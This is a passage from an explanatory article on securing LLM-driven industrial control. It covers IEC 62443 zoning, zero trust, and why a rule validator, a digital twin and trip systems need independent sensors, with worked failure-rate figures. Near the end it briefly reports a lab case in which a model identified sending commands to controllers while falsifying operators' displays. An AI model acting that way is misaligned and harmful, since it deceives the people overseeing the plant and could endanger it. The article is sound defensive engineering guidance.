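Under the IEC 62443 security series, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar protection needs and control the connections between them. The LLM and the PLC would normally be in different zones, with the gateway on the connection. The US National Security Agency went further in October 2026 with advice on "zero trust" for OT, as ExecutiveGov reported. Zero trust means designing a system as if an intruder may already be inside the network, and continually verifying users, devices and communications. A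 PLC that accepted every command from the gateway's address would not meet this principle. The advice is mainly for national security and defence systems.

### Why protection layers have to be independent

Safety engineers count a protection layer as independent only if it still works after the fault that caused the danger and after the other layers have failed. This condition is what allows them to multiply failure rates. Suppose a rule validator misses 5 per cent of bad commands and a digital twin misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, the share that passes both is

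0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that both read the same level sensor, and that in 2 per cent of cases a sensor fault defeats them together. In the other 98 per cent they miss commands independently, as before. The share that passes both becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 per cent, five times as much. If these were failure rates of a safety function, the shared sensor would lower it from level 2 to level 1.

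The tank's level sensor might stick at 800 litres while the real level is 910. The LLM proposes adding 30 litres a minute for ten minutes. The validator allows a setpoint above 20 only when the level is below 900, so it accepts the command. The tank drains at 20 litres a minute, so the twin, starting from 800 litres, predicts a level of 900 and accepts the command too. The real tank reaches 950 litres after four minutes. Both checks would have refused the command if they had received the true level.

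Adding more checks helps little if they all read the same sensor. The table includes a third check that misses 10 per cent of bad commands.

| Arrangement | Bad commands that pass |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 0.5% |
| Two checks with a shared sensor | 2.5% |
| Third check on the same sensor | 2.0% |
| Third check with its own sensor | 0.25% |

The same check is about eight times as effective with its own sensor. Improving the checks on the shared sensor can't bring the total below 2 per cent.

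Testing each check separately can hide how often both miss the same bad command. With the sensor faults included, the validator misses 6.9 per cent of bad commands and the twin misses 11.8 per cent. An engineer who multiplied these figures would expect 0.8 per cent to pass both checks, about a third of the true share. To measure the true share, the engineer has to send the same commands to both checks and include sensor faults.

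A rule validator and a digital twin may share a sensor, an outdated plant diagram or a computer, so one fault can affect both. In the beverage plant, the supervisor and the LLM use the same measurements, so the LLM's answer can't confirm that an alarm is genuine. A person who approves commands from a control-room screen relies on that screen being accurate, but in Booz Allen's laboratory a model identified the option of sending commands to controllers while falsifying the operators' displays. The agencies advise comparing AI output with other sensors, or with what a person can see and hear, which gives the operator a separate source of information.

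This is also why a safety instrumented system has separate equipment. If the tank's trip had its own level sensor but relied on the same inlet valve as the flow controller, a valve stuck open would defeat both the trip and every check on the LLM's commands.
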